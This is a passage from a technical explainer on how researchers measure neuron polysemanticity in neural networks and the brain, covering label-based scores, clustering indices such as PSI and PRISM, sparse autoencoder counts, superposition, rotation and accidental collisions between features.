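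A fairer test is recall at perfect precision, Gale and colleagues' term for the share of a class's photographs that activate a neuron more strongly than any photograph from outside the class. A perfect detector would score 1, but the best neuron in the study, another apparent Monarch detector, scored 0.08. At least one photograph of something else therefore activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did, even though the neuron had a precision of 0.97 and a class selectivity index of 0.9.

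In the layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons that Gale and colleagues studied had a class selectivity index above 0.9. Such a high score doesn't show that a neuron responds to only one class, because with a thousand classes, a neuron that responds equally to 53 of them and not to the rest would also score above 0.9.

The measures sometimes disagreed even about which class a neuron preferred. Gale and colleagues used a form of feature visualization to generate images for each neuron and asked people whether the images had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the two hidden layers they tested gave images that most people recognised as an object. For one of these neurons, people saw dogs in the generated images and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". An average depends on every photograph in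 a class, so many moderate responses to monitors can outweigh a few strong responses to dogs.

Network Dissection did no better in this comparison. Gale and colleagues looked at the three neurons with the highest IoU for "bus" in three other networks. None had a precision above 0.75 for ImageNet's bus classes, and at least one had a precision of 0, so none of the 60 photographs that activated it most was labelled as a bus. The labels may partly explain the low precision, because ImageNet names one object per photograph and a bus can appear in a photograph labelled as something else.

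I would not conclude from these scores that the Monarch neurons are polysemantic.

Gale and colleagues suggest that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature is a pattern of orange and black, for example, the neuron could be monosemantic and still match every label poorly. A poor match is evidence that the neuron doesn't represent that label, but it doesn't show how many features the neuron responds to. Researchers usually test separately whether such neurons matter to the network's output, by removing them.

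### Neurons that respond to n-grams

Text has no ready-made classes, so researchers who study language models have to construct their own labelled inputs. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the Pythia family of language models that respond to particular n-grams. The models they studied had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of the time.

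One experiment used 21 compound words whose parts mean something different separately, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, the researchers collected examples of the full phrase and examples with only one of its words, such as "social" followed by a different word. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the activations of very few neurons. When the classifier can use only one neuron, training it amounts to searching for the neuron that best separates the groups.

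This search found many neurons that separated a compound from its near misses almost perfectly. Judged only on these labelled examples, they would have seemed monosemantic, but when Gurnee and colleagues tested them on a much wider range of text, they responded to a huge variety of unrelated n-grams. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

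The network can still identify the compound by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise to largely different n-grams. Each neuron alone is ambiguous, since other inputs also activate it, some more strongly than "social security" does. But the sum of the three activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

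A neuron can score highly on labelled examples and still respond to other inputs, even when the label is roughly right. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. Section headings are closely related to titles, but an unrelated response could be missed in the same way.

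Other researchers counted single tokens and got much lower numbers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) treats any nonzero activation as a response and records which tokens trigger each neuron. For a substantial proportion of neurons in the lower half of the largest models it covers, just one to five tokens account for the neuron's activations. This doesn't contradict the results for Pythia, because the models, the thresholds and the items counted all differ. Pythia's activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, rarely gives an exact zero, so if every nonzero activation counted as a response, almost every neuron would count as responding to almost everything.

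### How many probe inputs are enough?

The compound-word neurons looked monosemantic because the labelled examples covered a tiny part of what the network receives. This problem is even harder for neuroscientists, because a patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) tried to estimate from such small samples how many things a cell responds to in total.

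Waydo and colleagues used data from 1,425 units in 11 patients, recorded over 34 sessions with an average of 88 pictures each. They assumed that every neuron responds to some unknown fraction of all possible pictures, rather than that each represents a single person or object, even though some units had responded only to the pictures of one celebrity. They calculated how probable each fraction was given the responses in a session, treating all fractions as equally likely beforehand. They analysed the neurons in a session together because silence in 42 neurons is much stronger evidence of a low fraction than silence in one.

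The average estimate was 0.54% with a strict threshold for a response and 1.2% with a looser one. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at 0.54% a neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them, even though it would usually respond to none or one of the pictures in a session.

A neuron that responds to 0.5% of 10,000 concepts responds to 50. If the experimenter presents 100 of the concepts at random, the neuron will respond to 0.5 of them on average. It has about a 61% chance of responding to none, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and a 9% chance of responding to more. So a neuron that responds to 50 concepts will most often look dead, and when it does respond, it will look monosemantic about three times out of four.

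Adding more probes helps only slowly. If a neuron responds to 1% of concepts, the chance that it responds to none of 300 random probes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A neuron that responds to none of the 300 could therefore still respond to up to about 1% of concepts, at 95% confidence, or 100 out of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular extra concept among 10,000, the experimenter would have to present 9,500 of them.

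Small probe sets also inflate averages over responsive neurons. A neuron that responds to at least one of 88 pictures has an observed rate of at least 1/88, or 1.1%, however low its true rate is. This may partly explain why the 1–3% in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* is higher than the strict estimate from Waydo and colleagues.

The estimate of 50 to 150 objects depends on several assumptions. Waydo and colleagues point out that the patients saw familiar people and places, which may have produced more responses than other pictures would, and that electrodes miss many silent cells. Both would make the true fraction lower than the estimate. But some silent neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and leaving out half of them raised the strict estimate from 0.54% to 0.9%. The total number of objects is also uncertain. If the cells represent only things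 the patient has seen recently, there may be only a few hundred candidates, and each cell might respond to one or a few.

The most doubtful assumption is that all neurons respond to the same fraction of pictures. With a fraction of 0.54%, Waydo and colleagues expected about 16 responsive neurons in a typical session, but on average they found only eight. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction, so the responses came from fewer neurons than expected. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, analysed later recordings and found that a single fraction fitted them extremely badly. For the hippocampus, they got a good fit from a model in which 7% of neurons respond to 2.6% of pictures and the other 93% respond to only 0.1%.

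Out of 10,000 objects, a neuron in the small group would respond to 260 and a neuron in the large group to ten, so an average across both groups describes neither. Neurons in the small group are also much easier to find. They are only 7% of the total, but with 100 pictures they would make up about 42% of the neurons that respond to at least one. A researcher who studied only the responsive neurons would therefore get a very misleading picture of a typical neuron.

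Magyar and Collins also argue that the graded measure of sparseness from Treves and Rolls can mislead for such cells. If a cell fires a little for most pictures and strongly for a few, the graded measure may mostly reflect variation among the weak responses, while a count of responses above a threshold includes only the strong ones.

Researchers can present far more inputs to an artificial network than to a patient, but rare responses are still easy to miss. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 300 million tokens for the inputs that most activated their "prime factors" neuron, they found a mixture of n-grams. When they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". They had missed this response in the smaller search, but it now filled so much of the top 20 that most of the other responses did not appear.

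Gurnee and colleagues met the same difficulty with a neuron that responds to French text and seems monosemantic. It also responds to French names in other languages, which is easy to explain, but no random sample can rule out a rare, unrelated response. They suggest looking at the neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text where French is unlikely to appear.

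## Can a neuron's meanings be counted without a list of concepts?

A labelled dataset can reveal only the meanings that somebody thought to label. To find others, an experimenter can collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and count the separate groups they form. For the cat and car neuron, people did this by looking at pictures. For thousands of neurons, researchers use another network to measure how similar the probe inputs are, then use the number of groups as a stand-in for the number of features.

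This other network turns each input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Similar inputs get embeddings that point in similar directions. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A common choice for images is CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, so a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" get similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups. The most popular one, k-means, needs the number of groups in advance. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups stop changing.

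*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) gives an early example of counting meanings by clustering. One neuron's top images showed apples, sports and, in just three cases, a net-like pattern, and the algorithm found three clusters. For another neuron, it found one cluster of underwater scenes, such as coral, and one of scuba divers. The two merged when the researchers raised the minimum distance between separate clusters, and either count seems defensible.

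### A score from two clusters

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid choosing the number for each neuron by always using two clusters. They take the photographs that activate a neuron most, typically 30 for ImageNet, crop each to the part that matters for the activation and embed the results. They then split the embeddings into two clusters, add up the embeddings in each and compare the two sums, v₁ and v₂:

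polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

A companion measure, clarity, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a neuron's images.

Suppose a neuron's top ten images are five cats and five cars. The cat embeddings all point in one direction, and the car embeddings all point in another at right angles to it. The polysemanticity score is 1. Of the 45 pairs of images, 20 have a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, so clarity is 0.44. With nine cats and one car, clarity rises to 0.8, but the polysemanticity score is still 1. A single unrelated image can therefore make a neuron look fully polysemantic, at least in this idealised case.

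The score doesn't really count meanings either. If the images showed cats, cars and teapots, all at right angles to one another, two of the three would have to share a cluster, and the score would again be 1. Ten photographs with nothing in common would also score 1.

Dreyer and colleagues tested their measures against the judgements of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the 20 image patches that activated a neuron most and said whether the patches showed one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. Control questions showed images from one clear neuron or a mixture from two, and the researchers kept 85 of 108 results after discarding those with too many wrong answers. They report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's judgements. The polysemanticity score matched people's answers better than clarity did.

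This is good evidence that the score detects whether a set of images has more than one theme. But the researchers coded "two" and "three or more" identically, so the study did not test whether anyone could count the themes. Participants also saw only the images that the neuron responded to most strongly, and the score is calculated from only those images too, so their agreement cannot show that those images represent the neuron well. *DUNE* (2026) adapts the score to compare methods for disentangling neurons, still using 30 examples and two clusters.

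### The Polysemanticity Index

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) require more evidence before they call a neuron polysemantic. To calculate their Polysemanticity Index (PSI), they take the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They embed the patches with CLIP, cluster them with k-means and compute three scores.

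- **Cluster quality, S.** For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), so a patch with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. S is the average over all patches, for whichever number of clusters from two to five makes it highest.
- **Label alignment, Q.** This is the normalized mutual information between the clusters and the class labels of the photographs. It is 1 if the clusters match the classes exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.
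- **Semantic distinctness, D.** Each cluster's average embedding is compared with the embeddings of 1,602 text prompts. D is the gap in similarity between the best prompt and the runner-up, averaged over clusters.

Each score could be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore compute it for randomised data as well, and express the real score as z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the random average. They convert z to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 for a score at chance level. PSI is the product of the three results:

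PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

A neuron at chance level on all three results scores 0.5³, or 0.125. Multiplying the results is more lenient than the logical AND that Gupta and Kumar compare it to, because a neuron whose label alignment is no better than chance can still score almost 0.5 if its other two results are close to 1.

PSI also relies on lists for everything except S. Q requires class labels, and the prompts for D come from a list of 267 names, each phrased in six ways.

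D's formula also doesn't compare clusters with one another, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" could each have a large gap and give a high D. And the gap can be small just because the second-best name is a rewording of the best one.

The main validation tested whether real neurons score higher than randomised data. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron outscores a randomly chosen randomised one, was 0.987 for the network's last block of layers and 0.940 for the block before it. This shows that a neuron's top patches are not a random collection, but the same would be true of a monosemantic neuron. S alone perfectly separated the last block from the randomised data, but Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that S can pick up trivial differences such as lighting.

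The perfect result for S is also hard to reconcile with the null they describe, which rotates all of a neuron's embeddings together at random. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters and their silhouette scores should stay the same.

Neurons in the last block had clearly higher PSI than those in the block before it, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But high-scoring neurons in the earlier block tended to respond to textures and simple patterns, while those in the last block responded to objects and their parts. Objects match class labels and prompts better than textures do, so PSI could rise with depth even if neurons in both blocks had the same number of meanings.

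Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by editing photographs, replacing the patch that activated a neuron most with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range, while a patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it. A patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered it, which is strange if the neuron has two meanings, because both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate it most. A mismatch between the new patch and its surroundings might explain the drop, but the result is weak support for a second meaning.

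The ranking of neurons is also unstable. Gupta and Kumar repeated the analysis with fewer patches and measured the rank correlation with the original, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. The correlation was about 0.21 with the top 10 patches and about 0.42 with the top 40. The original used the top 50, so dropping just the ten weakest patches reshuffles the neurons considerably. Replacing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for D across 200 neurons. PSI is too unstable to establish that one particular neuron is more polysemantic than another, but it may be useful for finding candidates to inspect, perhaps before applying a method such as PURE, which separates a neuron's meanings by tracing the circuits behind them.

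### Several descriptions for one neuron

For language models, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, compare descriptions in words. Earlier systems usually gave each neuron a single description, which hides any second meaning. PRISM gives it five:

1. Run excerpts of up to 512 tokens through the model and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these averages.
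3. Embed the excerpts and sort them into five clusters with k-means.
4. For each cluster, give the 20 excerpts with the highest averages to another language model, with the most active tokens marked, and have it describe what they share.
5. Embed the five descriptions and average the cosine similarity over all pairs.

The result is called a polysemanticity score, but a low value means a more polysemantic neuron. Using five clusters for every neuron is only a limited problem here, because a monosemantic neuron should get five similar descriptions and therefore a high score. Kopf and colleagues also apply PRISM to SAE latents, and for one latent, all five descriptions mentioned time and differed only in context.

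The score is reliable only if the descriptions are accurate. To check them, the researchers had a language model write ten texts to fit each description and tested whether these activated the neuron more strongly than 1,000 random texts did. On this test, 0.5 is chance level. They also varied the number of clusters for GPT-2 XL, an older language model, with these results.

| Clusters per neuron | Best description | Average description |
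|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The best description improves as the number of clusters grows, partly because there are more to choose from. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best still scored 0.65. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5, and it is still clearly higher. But the average description gets worse with more clusters, which they attribute to the clustering breaking up coherent patterns, so some of the five descriptions evidently add little.

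For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the average description scored only 0.52. The five descriptions for a neuron were often hardly more alike than descriptions drawn at random from different neurons. Kopf and colleagues take this to mean that these neurons have more diverse meanings. But the descriptions barely predict what activates the neurons, so it is at least as likely that many of them are wrong, and five wrong descriptions will look diverse even if the neuron has only one meaning.

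Seven people also labelled the clusters for eight neurons and latents and rated how coherent their own labels were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores, and were almost the same for one polysemantic neuron in GPT-2 XL (0.40 and 0.38). This is encouraging, but eight cases are too few to show how reliable the score is.

*NeuronScope* (2026) reverses part of this procedure by splitting a neuron's explanation into separate statements and then clustering them. The statements for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B formed several well-separated groups.

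### Choosing the number of clusters

None of these scores gives a convincing count of meanings. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also uses five clusters for every neuron, because using more mostly repeated the same labels. In *SPICE* (2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues criticised such preset numbers and introduced a method that sets the number automatically for each neuron.

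One automatic approach is to try several numbers of clusters and keep the one with the best silhouette score. PSI does this, and so does *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), with a different clustering algorithm. But a silhouette score compares each input with the nearest other cluster, so it needs at least two clusters and cannot by itself identify a neuron with one meaning. Gupta and Kumar found that two or three clusters best described most high-scoring neurons, but two was the lowest number they allowed.

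A mixture model is another way to infer the number. It treats the data as coming from several bell-shaped groups, called components, and estimates where each one lies. A Dirichlet process allows the number of components to grow with the data. Before its position is taken into account, a new point has a probability of α/(n + α) of starting a new component, where n is the number of earlier points and α is a constant. With α = 1 and 50 earlier points, the probability is 1 in 51. New components are therefore unlikely unless the data support them. Unlike a silhouette score, this approach can also give an answer of one component.

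*DPMI*, a 2026 paper by Gupta and Kumar, who also developed PSI, fits such a model for each neuron. Its score, the Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index, combines the number of components with how well separated they are. The paper measures separation by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and reaches its maximum when they do not overlap. Components that nearly coincide therefore add little to the score.

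Unlike PSI, DPMI has been tested on neurons whose polysemanticity was known independently. On a toy benchmark, it outperformed seven other measures, with a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true values and an AUROC of 0.877. The second test used a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The independent standard came from Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The correlation was only 0.255, which means that the standard accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the ranking. Gupta and Kumar emphasise that this correlation is statistically significant, with p below 10⁻⁸, but a correlation this weak reaches that level of significance with about 500 neurons.

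Removing the Dirichlet process, which they call essential, lowered the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045, so most of the method's performance must come from something else. Researchers must also still choose the constant α, and a larger value makes new components more likely.

Across six architectures, neurons in language models scored an average of 0.803 standard deviations higher than neurons in vision models. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a random language neuron outscores a random vision neuron about 71% of the time. The reported p-value is below 10⁻¹²⁹, but neurons within one network are not independent samples, and six architectures are few to generalize from. The difference could also come partly from the inputs, since texts and images may form components for different reasons.

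### Weaker responses

Most of these methods use only a neuron's strongest responses, which has the same effect as a very high threshold. ImageNet's test set of 50,000 photographs has 50 per class on average. If a neuron responds strongly to one class and somewhat less to another, the first class can fill all 30 places in a SemanticLens sample, making the neuron look monosemantic. A larger dataset can make this worse, as it did for Gurnee and colleagues' "prime factors" neuron.

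PRISM reduces the problem by sampling across the top 1% of activations rather than taking only the very highest. But averaging over a whole excerpt creates another problem, because a strong response to one token in 512 hardly changes the average. An excerpt with weak responses to many tokens can therefore rank above one with a single strong response.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that in vision models the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from those that cause the highest, and can't be reliably predicted from them. This is a serious objection to counting meanings from the top 30 or 50 inputs. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead, and they judge the description by how well it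 predicts activations for new images.

Another solution is to examine different levels of activation separately. *Clustered Compositional Explanations* divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a description for each. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) starts with the concepts instead. For each concept, it computes the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activations and assigns the concept a range around that average. Different concepts tend to have different averages, so one neuron can carry several meanings at different levels of activation. But both methods need labelled concepts, so they still depend on the list that clustering was meant to avoid.

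### What the embedding treats as similar

The embedding replaces an explicit list of concepts with whatever distinctions its training produced. Some evidence suggests that these distinctions are sensible. In another experiment, Dreyer and colleagues made three sets of images, two from one neuron and one from another, and asked people to find the odd one out. People were right in 85.6% of cases, while choosing by embedding similarity was right in over 97%. But the researchers picked the neurons at random, and two random neurons usually have quite different themes, so the test provides little evidence about harder cases, such as coral and scuba divers.

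Agreement with people also depends on the embedding model. Dreyer and colleagues compared four models on similarity judgements and found that newer, more capable versions of CLIP agreed better with people. This is a good reason to prefer those versions, but a model can resemble human judgement without matching the features of the network under study.

An embedding can separate inputs that activate a neuron for the same reason. One that groups images by object would probably separate the dogs from the spoon that activate the fur neuron in *Feature Visualization*. The same can happen with text. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, warn that a neuron may respond to a shared word rather than to two concepts. A neuron that detects the word "bank" would respond to texts about lenders and texts about rivers. An embedding based on meaning would put these texts in separate clusters,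 making the neuron look polysemantic even though it detects a single word.

The opposite error, counting two features as one, is also possible. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish, which are similar in meaning but may be very different features to a network that distinguishes the two animals. If one neuron responded to both, an embedding that put them together would miss a real difference. Changing the number of clusters cannot fix this, because the distances between embeddings don't capture the difference.

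### Counting features in a learned dictionary

Researchers can also take the features from the network itself. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, one per latent, and each direction has an entry for every neuron. This entry is how much the latent adds to that neuron's activation when the SAE rebuilds the layer. The entries form a table like the one for toy models, with latents in place of known features. Researchers can then count the latents whose largest entry, in absolute value, is for a given neuron.

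*How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 latents to count how many latents had each neuron as their main direction, in a small language model trained on simple children's stories. Many neurons were the main direction for only a handful of latents, but neuron 703 was the main direction for 475.

A neuron can have the largest entry in a latent's direction and still account for little of that direction, so it would be wrong to conclude that neuron 703 has 475 meanings. Anders measured each neuron's contribution by squaring its entry and dividing by the sum of all the squared entries. For most of the latents he examined, even the top ten neurons together contributed less than half. Among the latents assigned to neuron 703, those with the highest activations were fairly easy to label, but the neuron contributed little to their directions.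 The latents it contributed more to were harder to interpret.

Some of the 475 may also be variations on one meaning. Anders found several latents for the phrase "Once upon a time" and several for verbs ending in "-ing". Deciding whether to merge them is the same problem as deciding whether scuba divers belong with coral. The SAE is also imperfect. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for removing the activations altogether.

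The count can also be too low. It includes only the largest entry in each column of the table, whereas a neuron's polysemanticity depends on its whole row. A neuron with moderate entries for a thousand latents has a count of zero if, for each of those latents, some other neuron has a larger entry. Because every latent has exactly one main neuron, barring ties, the counts for all the neurons must add up to 32,768. Training an SAE with twice as many latents would double the average count without changing the network.

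## What does a high count reveal about how the network stores features?

A neuron can respond to two unrelated features whether its layer has too few neurons for the features it stores, exactly enough, or far more than it needs. A high count therefore does not show that the layer is short of neurons. The count can also be high because the experimenter's list leaves out the property that the neuron actually detects. One neuron's responses are not enough to tell these cases apart. The experimenter has to compare the features' directions across the whole layer, and sometimes has to question the list itself.

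### Superposition

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must be polysemantic, with nonzero weights for several features. If every neuron had a nonzero weight for at most one feature, the layer could represent no more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features of varying importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

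Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the reading along each of the other two is about −0.81. A ReLU at the output removes the negative readings, but the 0.31 readings remain as interference unless a negative bias cancels them.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure this kind of sharing with a quantity called capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a layer devotes to a feature:

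Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the list of weights from feature i to the layer's neurons, and the sum runs over all features, including i. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, every term except its own is zero and the capacity is 1. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller.

If two features share one neuron and each has a weight of 1, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If the weights are 2 and 1, the capacities are 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. They add up to 1 in both cases because there is only one neuron to share. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a layer's capacities never add up to more than its number of dimensions. When five features form a regular pentagon in two dimensions, each has a capacity of 0.4, for a total of 2. The toy model from Jermyn and colleagues compresses 512 features into 64 numbers,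 so the average capacity after compression is at most 64/512, or one eighth.

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out which features end up sharing. Their model has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, in which the weight v of each feature is its importance. Under the best possible allocation, a feature's capacity is

C = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v/λ − 2/(k − 3)

except that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The kurtosis, k, is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large, as rare features are. With k = 11 and λ = 1, the formula becomes 1.25v − 0.25. A feature of importance 1 gets a full dimension, a feature of importance 0.6 gets half of one, and anything at or below 0.2 gets nothing.

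The formula applies only when k is above 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve. At or below 3, the model fully represents the most important features and ignores the others, with no sharing between features. So a high count partly reflects the data. For a given number of features and neurons, features may share heavily if they are rare and not at all if they are common.

A capacity of one half doesn't show whether the network can use both features. Squaring the overlaps removes their signs, so two features on one neuron have the same capacity whether their weights are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the second case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature is on with probability p, and the neuron has no activation function, so its output h is 1 when only the first feature is on and −1 when only the second is on. A later layer can recover the first feature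 as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). These estimates are wrong only when both features are on and cancel out, so they explain a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 for features that are on 1% of the time.

If both weights are 1, however, a value of 1 could come from either feature, and no decoder can account for more than half of the variance. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as requiring both that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. Taken alone, a neuron with weights of 1 and 1 fails the second requirement. Other neurons may supply the missing information, as with the three neurons that jointly identified "social security" in the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues.

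### Rotation

Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own and the features don't overlap. Suppose there are two neurons and two features. The first feature has the direction (1, 1), where each number is its weight for one neuron, and the second has the direction (1, −1). Each neuron has a nonzero weight for both features, but the directions are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 2²/(2² + 0²), or 1.

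The two features don't interfere here. If they have strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, the weighted sums for the two neurons are 0.8 and 0.4. Half of their total is 0.6 and half of their difference is 0.2, so a later layer can recover both strengths exactly. Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary of interpretability terms, according to which superposition implies polysemanticity but not the reverse. Chan had noticed that many researchers and grantmakers conflated the two, which sometimes led to confused research proposals.

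Rotating all the feature directions together can change the counts without changing any feature's capacity. For example, Elhage and colleagues' network stored four features as two opposite pairs. If the pairs lie along the two axes, each hidden unit has nonzero weights for two features, but rotating the arrangement by 45° gives each unit nonzero weights for all four. If the directions have equal length, each feature's capacity is one half in both cases. The rotated network also gives exactly the same outputs, because the model's hidden layer has no activation function. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers in which something, usually an activation function, distinguishes the individual units from other directions.

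A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. In the example with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second neuron's sum is −1 when only the second feature is on, and a ReLU would replace this with 0. The sum would also become 0 whenever the second feature is stronger than the first, so the layer would lose information about their separate strengths. A bias of 1 on the second neuron would prevent this for strengths between 0 and 1, but giving each feature its own neuron is simpler.

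Some calculations are easier if the features don't line up with individual neurons. Chan's example is multiplication. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a layer of ReLUs can approximate the product using some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. An experimenter who varies x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both, even though the layer has only two quantities to represent. Chan has some sympathy with the view that x + y and x − y are the natural features, which would make these neurons monosemantic. But he doubts that such cases explain the most obvious polysemantic neurons in language models, which respond strongly to things that are almost certainly unrelated.

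### Accidental collisions

Features can also share a neuron by chance in a layer with plenty of neurons to spare. Suppose each of n features ends up on one of m neurons at random. Any given pair of features lands on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/2m

If each of 256 features is assigned at random to one of 2,048 neurons, we should expect about 16 pairs of features to share a neuron (32,640 possible pairs divided by 2,048), even though there are eight neurons for every feature. With the same number of neurons, 65 features are enough to expect one such pair.

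*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, explains how training can make such coincidences permanent. Their network learns to reproduce its input, and each training input has exactly one feature on. The training objective also penalises the total size of the hidden activations. For each feature, the reconstruction part of the objective enlarges the weights in proportion to their current size, while the penalty shrinks them all at the same fixed rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight for it.

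If two features have the same winning neuron, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature produces a false reading of the other, so training shrinks both weights until the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs differ, one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then removes the false reading, so sharing the neuron does not increase the loss and both features stay on it.

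About half of the collisions have opposite signs, so a network with n features and m neurons should have roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, for which the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and 4 in the largest. They report that the measured numbers followed the predicted trend and that the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. An experimenter who counted only positive responses would miss all of these neurons, because the second feature makes the activation negative.

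Each feature in such a pair has a capacity of one half, as in superposition. The two cases differ in how much of the layer's total capacity the features use, as in these three small examples.

| Arrangement | Features | Neurons | Weights of the first neuron | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 2 | 1 | 1, −1 | ½ | 1 out of 1 |
| Rotation | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 out of 2 |
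| Accidental collision | 2 | 10 | 1, −1 | ½ | 1 out of 10 |

In every row, the first neuron has nonzero weights for two features. In the last row, nine neurons are idle, so each feature could easily have had its own neuron. Shi and colleagues' two conditions would classify this accidental pair as superposition, because the directions overlap and a decoder can recover both features. But Shi and colleagues also define a packing degree, which is the number of recoverable features that share dimensions in this way, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. With 256 features and 2,048 neurons, the packing degree cannot exceed one eighth.

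Adding neurons also affects the two kinds of sharing differently. Superposition becomes unnecessary once there are as many neurons as features, but accidental collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features (65,536 neurons for 256 features). Jermyn and colleagues found that, with 512 features, their networks' loss barely improved beyond 512 neurons, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. This suggests that some of the sharing in their smaller networks was avoidable.

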